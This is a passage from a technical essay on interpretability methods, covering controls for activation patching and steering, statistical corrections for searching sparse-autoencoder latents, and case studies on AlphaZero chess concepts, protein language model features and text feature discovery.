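This control may even be too strict. Since option effects account for about 95% of those differences, a direction fitted to shuffled labels probably still carries information about the cues. The failure therefore shows that the effect depends little on pairing the right options, but not that the model ignores the cue. Shuffling each question separately also changes which options the procedure compares with each other, as Eftekharizadeh acknowledges.

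Researchers also need to measure how much each intervention changes the activations, because directions of equal length can produce very different edits. In Llama-3.2-3B, the shuffled directions removed 0.83 to 1.04 times as much as the cue direction, which made the comparison between them fair. The covariance-matched direction removed about 1.9 times as much as the cue direction.

A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test in a second version of the experiment, which replaced the activation's value along the direction with its value under the other cue. The effect was only 0.00047, and the cue direction changed the activation about three times as much as the shuffled directions and twelve times as much as the covariance-matched directions. Some imbalance is inherent in this version because the cue direction is designed to follow the difference between the two cues. Scaling all the edits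 to the same size would make the comparison fairer. The other two models showed no detectable effect or a negligible effect.

The cue also stayed in the prompt, so the models could have read it by another route while generating the explanation. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats the failures as a lack of evidence that the models used the cue.

### Two explanations that pass the same test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a tiny network to show the problem of alternative routes. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output $Y$ is 1 if either unit is 1.

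One researcher claims that the network works through $A$ alone, and another claims the same of $B$. A common test keeps the units named in an explanation, sets all the others to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same. Both explanations pass, because $Y$ still equals $X$ when only one of $A$ and $B$ is set to 0. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help, because each names one unit.

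Setting a unit to 1 when the input is 0 separates them:

| Input and intervention | Actual output | "Only A" predicts | "Only B" predicts | "A or B" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X = 0$, none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X = 1$, none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X = 0$, set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $X = 0$, set $B$ to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only "A or B" predicts every row correctly. Removing one unit at a time can mislead. Removing $A$ alone changes nothing, and neither does removing $B$ alone, so a researcher might conclude that the network uses neither. In a large network, the backup route may operate only in certain contexts, so it is much harder to find the intervention that exposes it.

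### When a successful intervention creates its own route

Setting $A$ to the value it would have for another input is an example of activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a network into another. Patching also needs a control, because any activation from another run can disturb the output. Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced an answer into the run that explained it. The effect was almost the same whether the activations came from a prompt with the original cue (0.194) or a different one (0.189), so nearly all of it was unrelated to which option the cue named.

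Researchers can also patch a single direction $v$ of length 1. If the two runs have activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, patching from the first into the second gives

$$h_2' = h_2 + (v \cdot h_1 - v \cdot h_2)\,v.$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching along $v$ can change the output as expected even if the network does not normally use $v$. Suppose $v$ is an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions. The first differs between the prompts, but later layers don't use it. The second can change the output, but it is normally dormant because it has the same value for both prompts.

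Let the activations along these two directions be $h_1 = (1, 0)$ and $h_2 = (-1, 0)$, with $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Then $v \cdot h_1 - v \cdot h_2 = \sqrt{2}$, and the patched activation is

$$h_2' = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The dormant direction now has a value of 1, which it had in neither run, and the output changes. A researcher who saw only the output would think that $v$ carries the feature the network uses.

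Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a task where a language model chooses between two names in a sentence. Patching it seemed to change the model's information about the names' positions, although an earlier analysis had found that the layer they patched contributed very little to the task. They do not reject the method altogether. In the same task, patching also found a direction that the model does appear to use, and they confirmed this with further experiments.

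Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet this definition of an illusion, so the definition can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

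The dispute is about how to classify such cases and how often they occur, and the calculation above holds either way. Researchers can check for this problem by splitting $v$ into a part that later layers ignore and a dormant part that can affect them, then patching each separately. In the example, patching the ignored part changes the activation but not the output, and patching the dormant part changes nothing because both runs have the same value there. If patching $v$ changes the output but patching either part alone does not, the patch has probably activated a pathway that the network does not normally use for these prompts.

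## When does a discovered feature count as a new finding?

Suppose a latent beats its random baselines, keeps its description on new text, and changes the output when a researcher steers with it. It may still track nothing more surprising than praise. To call it a discovery, the researcher also has to say what is new about it, and there are three possibilities:

| What is new | Example | Evidence it needs |
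|---|---|---|
| The concept itself | A chess plan that no player has described | Experts lack the concept but can learn it from examples and apply it to new cases |
| Its presence in this network | A protein model that marks a motif biologists already know | The feature passes the controls for learning and for rival properties, and earlier work on the network has not reported it |
| The way the network represents it | A known motif that no single neuron tracks but a combination of neurons does | The proposed representation fits better than the alternatives, in more than one trained network |

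Most of the results described so far are findings about networks. For example, Dalvi and colleagues found that BERT puts percentages and sums of money in separate clusters, but people already knew the difference between the two. Only a claim to have found a new concept also needs evidence about what people already know.

### Why an unmatched feature may be a known one

A feature that matches none of the researchers' labels may seem new only because the list of labels is incomplete. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2, a language model for amino acid sequences. They compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a reviewed protein database, and fewer than 20% of the latents matched one. One unmatched latent was for the hexapeptide beta helix, a structure that biologists have already named but that has no Swiss-Prot annotation.

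Simon and Zou also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe 1,200 latents and use the descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate them. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. How well Claude could describe a latent correlated only weakly (0.11) with how well the latent matched Swiss-Prot concepts. Claude worked from each protein's Swiss-Prot entry, including free text, so its accurate descriptions probably draw mostly on biology that people have already written down.

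A list can also have the right category but lack many of its members. *The evolution of function within the Nudix homology clan* checked a 2013 release of another database, Gene Ontology Annotation, against published experiments on the Nudix family of proteins. Of 171 enzymes that biochemists had characterised, only 25 had a correct functional annotation backed by experimental evidence, and 106 had no experimental annotation. A perfect detector of these functions would appear to make many errors if researchers scored it against that database.

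### The cost of searching thousands of latents

A researcher who reads through an SAE's latents looking for something interesting is running thousands of informal tests. If the researcher tests 16,384 latents for a link with irony at a significance threshold of 0.05, and none is linked to irony, about 819 (16,384 × 0.05) will still pass.

The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. In the Monte Carlo test described earlier, the smallest possible $p$ with $B$ null draws is $1/(B+1)$, so reaching this threshold requires

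$$B + 1 \ge \frac{16{,}384}{0.05} = 327{,}680,$$

or 327,679 null draws. That may be feasible if each draw only shuffles the labels, because the researcher can reuse the stored activations. It is hopeless if each draw needs a new random network and a new SAE. Those SAEs raise another problem, because latent 1,507 in one of them has no counterpart in the original, so there is nothing to compare it with individually.

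A cheaper test compares each latent with the best latent from every null run. Let $T_j$ be the score of latent $j$ in the trained network, and let $M_b$ be the highest score of any latent in null run $b$. Then

$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{b : M_b \ge T_j\}}{B+1}.$$

For the best latent, this is the same Monte Carlo test as before, with the highest score as the statistic. No latent can pass unless the best one does, so the chance of any false hit stays at or below the threshold. Nineteen null runs are enough to reach a p-value of 0.05. The test also accounts for near-duplicate latents, because the null runs contain them too. Bonferroni instead treats each copy as a separate test.

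Comparing a latent's score with the best score from each null run works only if scores are comparable across latents. A latent that is active on only three sentences can easily match a label perfectly by chance. If an SAE has many such latents, nearly every null run will contain a perfect score, which no latent in the trained network can beat. Researchers can avoid this by setting a minimum number of active sentences or by testing rare and common latents separately.

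### Accepting some false hits, then confirming

Ruling out even one false hit is too strict when the aim is to draw up a list of candidates. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false hits among all hits. The researcher sorts the $m$ values of $p$ from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and accepts the first $k$ latents, where $q$ is the share of false hits the researcher will tolerate. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, and under some forms of positive dependence. With $q = 0.05$ and 1,000 accepted latents out of 16,384, the threshold is about 0.003, which takes only 327 null draws. Up to 50 of the 1,000 would then be false on average, and the procedure cannot tell which.

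This requires a separate $p$-value for each latent, so it suits shuffled labels. With random networks, the researcher can instead count how many latents exceed a given score in the trained network and in the random ones. If 1,000 do in the trained network and an average of 40 do in the random ones, roughly 4% of the 1,000 are probably false positives.

Neither correction removes the upward bias in a latent's score when it is selected for scoring highest. If 16,384 meaningless latents have normally distributed scores, the best one will typically be about four standard deviations above the average, but its expected score on fresh data is only average. The researcher should therefore choose a few candidates, write down their definitions, and test them on data that played no part in the search. Testing 20 candidates this way lowers the Bonferroni threshold only to 0.0025, and 399 null draws are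 enough to produce a p-value that low. It also helps to check that a candidate reappears when the SAE is retrained from a different random start.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people lack in AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself. They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge", which must be useful for a task and contain nothing irrelevant. Their method has four steps:

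1. Collect positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagree about the best move. This favours ideas that it learned late in training.
2. Compare the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with worse lines that it also considered. Find a sparse direction along which the activations on the preferred line are at least as high at every step (or at least as low, for something AlphaZero avoids).
3. Check whether the concept can be taught. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that agrees with the teacher on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It trains on some of those positions and is tested on others.
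4. Check whether the direction fits AlphaZero's games better than human games.

Schut and colleagues tested directions found in this way on concepts with known labels. At the layer they used most, the directions satisfied the method's constraints on new positions 99% of the time for the presence of a piece and 92% of the time for strategic themes. This is a positive control for the method's ability to find directions, but it doesn't test whether the method can identify new concepts.

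The teaching test removed 97.6% of the candidates. It had a good control, because students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less on the concept than students trained on examples of the concept.

For the novelty test, Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from games between people, and ran both sets through AlphaZero. From each set of activations they extracted $k$ perpendicular directions that summarise it, $u_i^{\text{AZ}}$ and $u_i^{\text{human}}$. The novelty score of a concept direction $v$ is

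$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\rVert^2.$$

A positive score means AlphaZero's games reconstruct the direction more accurately. Concepts had to score above zero for every $k$ tried, which removed 27.1% of those remaining. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

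The novelty score compares two collections of games, so it is only indirect evidence about what people know. Players may understand an idea but rarely reach positions where it applies. The directions also came from AlphaZero's own play, so they could fit its games better even if the idea is not new. A useful negative control would be to find directions for familiar concepts, such as control of space, in the same way and then score them. If these also pass, the filter does not detect novelty.

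The experiment with people is more direct. Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles and solved new ones for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
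|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, one of them by a single puzzle. But no grandmasters trained on random positions, as some of the students had. The grandmasters may have become better at guessing AlphaZero's moves in general, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier; Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. Teaching half the puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations for unrelated positions would distinguish learning the concept from learning AlphaZero's style.

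The grandmasters called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural". In one concept, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the opponent's king. Schut and colleagues say this idea is known, but the queen sacrifice it later makes possible is potentially new. They conclude that AlphaZero often combines familiar concepts in ways that go against human chess principles. This evidence suggests new combinations and priorities more than entirely unfamiliar concepts.

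### Missing labels in a protein database

Simon and Zou had a much larger search to control. For each layer of ESM-2, they compared 10,240 latents with 433 concepts at five activation thresholds, which gives about 22 million combinations. They counted a match only if its F1 exceeded 0.5 both in the 25,000 proteins used for the search and in another 25,000. The second set may not be fully independent, because Simon and Zou do not describe keeping related proteins together when they split the data.

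They also repeated the analysis on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. The trained model had up to 2,548 latents in a layer that matched biological concepts, while the shuffled copy had none. The shuffled copy did have hundreds of latents that responded to a single type of amino acid, just as Heap and colleagues' random language models had latents for single words. A binding site is harder to detect from the input alone because it depends on the surrounding amino acids, so biological concepts are a stricter test of learning than automated descriptions of text latents.

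The F1 score is lenient in that a latent gets credit for a whole domain if it responds to any part of it. A domain is a section of a protein with its own structure or function, and it can be hundreds of amino acids long. One latent responds to just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, so its recall is 0.011 when calculated per amino acid but 1.0 per domain. The same rule applied to the shuffled model, so it can't explain the difference between the two models.

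Simon and Zou found that at most 46 neurons in a layer matched a concept, compared with 2,548 latents, and they take this as strong evidence that ESM-2 stores concepts in superposition. But each layer has 320 neurons and 10,240 latents, so the shares that matched are 14% and 25%. The number of different concepts matched, 15 for neurons and 143 for latents, is more informative, but latents also had 32 times as many chances to match. A set of 10,240 random directions would be a fairer comparison than the neurons alone.

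Simon and Zou's most interesting results came from latents that seemed to activate on the wrong proteins. One latent activates on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif found in Nudix proteins. All but one of the proteins that activated it strongly had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou looked up the remaining protein in InterPro, another protein database, which listed a Nudix motif for it. A second latent led them to a protein whose peptidase S1 domain was missing from Swiss-Prot but present in InterPro.

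InterPro confirms both facts independently of ESM-2, but its entries also show that biologists had already recorded them. The latents revealed gaps in Swiss-Prot but no new biology. The InterPro check also confirmed only that the motif or domain occurs somewhere in the protein, not that it occurs at the position the latent marked. Two successful examples don't give a success rate, which would require looking up every protein that activates a latent but lacks its label and counting how often another source supports the label.

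A third latent might help identify new binding sites. It activates near where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Most of the proteins that activate it have no labelled binding sites, so Simon and Zou used the labelled sites in one protein to propose sites in the others. They say these proposals still need validation.

*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports a similar mix of known and possible new findings. It applied SAEs to a model trained to predict the temperature at which nanobodies (small antibody fragments) unfold. Latents associated with high stability picked out known causes, such as disulfide bonds, and also amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. The known causes serve as positive controls, while the role of the other amino acids is still a hypothesis. A laboratory could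 test it by replacing each of these amino acids and measuring whether the nanobody unfolds at a lower temperature.

### New clusters and correlations in text

SAEs can also help researchers find patterns in text written by people or models. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran documents through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded each latent's highest activation in each document. They used Llama only to process the documents, so their findings are about the documents rather than Llama.

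One application looks for concepts that unexpectedly occur together. The score is normalised pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)},$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of documents that activate latent $i$ and $p(i,j)$ the share that activate both. It is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for latents that always occur together. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", Jiang and colleagues kept only pairs whose descriptions differ in meaning.

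The search covers 1.9 billion pairs, formed from about 61,500 labelled latents. Rare latents are especially risky because a single coincidence can look like a perfect correlation. If two latents are each active in only one of $N$ documents, and it is the same document, all three shares are $1/N$ and the score is $\log N / \log N = 1$. Jiang and colleagues checked the pairs by having a language model judge, for each concept separately, which documents contained it, and then recalculated the scores. The pairs from SAEs held up better than those from two baselines, a topic model and a language model that read the documents and proposed correlations.

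As a positive control, they also planted ten texts with artificial correlations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered these correlations, but the language model found them inconsistently when the researchers shuffled the texts.

The claim to have found new clusters is weaker. Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 written solutions to school mathematics problems, using only latents whose descriptions resembled "step by step reasoning". The clusters differed in how the solutions were written. One used transitions such as "First" and "Then", and another used connectives such as "so" and "since". The two baselines, ordinary text embeddings and embeddings that accept an instruction about what to focus on, grouped the problems by content, such as money or time.

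These clusters are new only in the sense that the two baselines missed them. People already know that some writers use "First" and "Then", and counting such words might produce similar groups. Some of the cluster descriptions were also less reliable. When a language model assigned solutions to clusters using only the descriptions, it recovered 55 to 75% of each of the three SAE clusters shown, compared with 42 to 98% for clusters from ordinary embeddings.

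The strongest result is a prediction about another model's behaviour. In a sample of 10,000 training examples for Tulu 3, a chat model, Jiang and colleagues found that latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompts tended to occur with a latent for "hope" in the responses, because many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline had missed this. The researchers then wrote new prompts that varied five features separately and gave them to Tulu 3. It used the phrase most often when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes used it even for coding problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a different model trained from the same base, never used it. This experiment would have been convincing regardless of where the idea came from.

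### Can independent annotators apply the definition?

A finding is hard to confirm if nobody else can tell when the feature is present. *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement* (Wang, Xu and Yang, 2026) proposes two requirements for features that classify text. Independent annotators who see only the definition must agree on which texts have the feature, and the feature must not be a paraphrase of the label it predicts.

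They measure agreement by Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of texts on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each annotator says "yes" to a random 5% of texts, they will agree on $0.05^2 + 0.95^2 = 90.5\%$ of them, but $\kappa$ will be 0. Wang and colleagues require at least 0.70. If the annotators make independent errors at the same rate, this limits each one's error rate to $(1-\sqrt{0.70})/2$, or about 8%.

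A feature may also predict a label well only because it paraphrases the label. For predicting whether a news story is about sport, a rival method produced the feature "mention of athlete or sports team", which was 97% accurate on its own but restates the question. Wang and colleagues detect such cases by the correlation between feature and label, which was 0.94 here. They suggest limiting this correlation but did not enforce a limit in their experiments, because they wanted to see whether their method would avoid paraphrases without one. The highest correlation for their method was 0.59.

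One method prompts a language model to describe what distinguishes pairs of similar texts with different labels. Two other language models then apply each proposed definition, and the method keeps a feature only if their answers agree and the feature improves prediction. Its average accuracy over ten tasks was 70.8%, practically the same as a rival method's 70.7%. Classifiers that used the full text embedding, with no named features, reached 78.2%.

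The human audit used 232 online raters in two separate studies:

| | Paraphrase study | Agreement study |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 38 | 194 |
| Tasks | All ten | Two (sarcasm, science and technology news) |
| What raters did | Scored each feature from 1 (gives away the label) to 5 (independent of it) | Applied each definition to the same 25 texts |
| Minimum after exclusions | Three raters per task | Three raters per feature |
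| Result | The new method scored higher on all ten tasks | Average $\kappa$ of 0.69 and 0.68, against 0.27 and 0.45 for the rival |

The new features were much clearer than the rival's, though the human average fell just short of the 0.70 that Wang and colleagues require of language models. Agreement between language models can be misleading. On five news features that require understanding the text, the models had an average $\kappa$ of 0.75 with each other, while people had only 0.39. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Many of the other features are fixed text patterns that a computer applies, so agreement between models on them is automatically perfect.

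Neither requirement tests whether a feature is new. "Contains a final game score" is clear and doesn't just restate "sport", but it isn't a new finding. The correlation limit can also reject a good finding, since a reliable, previously unknown sign of deception would correlate strongly with deception. Reading a feature's definition is a better way to tell whether it only paraphrases the original concept. If a concept is new to people, annotators may not agree on it until someone has taught it to them, as with the chess puzzles, so their agreement should be measured on new examples after training.

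### Asking a language model to propose features

If a language model can find the same feature by reading the text, finding it did not require analyzing activations. Researchers who claim to have discovered a new concept should therefore run this simpler method as a baseline.

*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) presents a careful method for finding features in texts. GPT-4o compares each text with five others and proposes features. The method groups similar proposals and drops any that apply to fewer than 5% of texts. It then builds the final set one feature at a time, each time adding the feature that most improves another language model's predictions of the texts when given their features.

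The test used encyclopedia entries, news articles and product reviews with known categories. The final features matched the categories better than 50 features that GPT-4o proposed after a single request, and they reached 95% of their peak performance with half as many features. The crucial step was selecting features by how well they help predict the text. The comparison somewhat favours the longer method, because the single request included only 100 of the 500 texts. Recovering known categories is a positive control, so it does not show that the method finds anything new.

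Language models are good at proposing broad features that a reader would recognise. In the comparisons by Jiang and colleagues, they proposed properties such as "flawed reasoning", while the SAE method produced narrower ones, such as asking a clarifying question. The SAE method also used roughly an eighth to half as many tokens as the language model method, partly because researchers can reuse the activations across comparisons.

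This baseline is not relevant to claims about a network, because BERT may represent a feature that any reader could have listed. A strong text-only baseline can be unfair to a probe for the same reason.

### Must a discovery be useful?

Schut and colleagues require a concept to be useful, meaning that another agent can learn it and perform better. On this view, a cluster or latent is only a description until someone uses it to solve a task or confirms a prediction based on it. The requirement guards against reading meaning into lists of examples, which people do easily. Applied to the results of Jiang and colleagues, it would correctly count the confirmed prediction about Tulu 3 as a finding and the clusters of mathematics solutions as descriptions.

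But usefulness needs controls as much as accuracy does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a test of usefulness can still produce a false positive if it lacks a null model or a measure of uncertainty. The grandmasters' improvement is hard to interpret for this reason. Usefulness on a task is also the wrong standard for some findings. The claim that BERT separates percentages from sums of money is either true or false, even if it never helps anyone do anything.

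The opposing view is that a description can be valuable before anyone has tested it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical framework because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. Jiang and colleagues had to notice Tulu 3's odd phrase before they could test it, and a rule against publishing untested patterns would keep other researchers from seeing many that they could test. But readers may mistake an interesting example for a result, especially when they don't know that it was the best of 16,384.

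Before calling something a finding, it is better to require a confirmed prediction than usefulness on a task, because only the first requirement applies to all three kinds of novelty. Untested descriptions are still worth publishing if researchers call them hypotheses, report how many candidates they examined and how they chose among them, and say what result would prove them wrong. The binding sites that Simon and Zou propose come close to meeting these conditions, because they concern particular positions in particular proteins, and a biochemist could change those amino acids and test whether the protein still binds.
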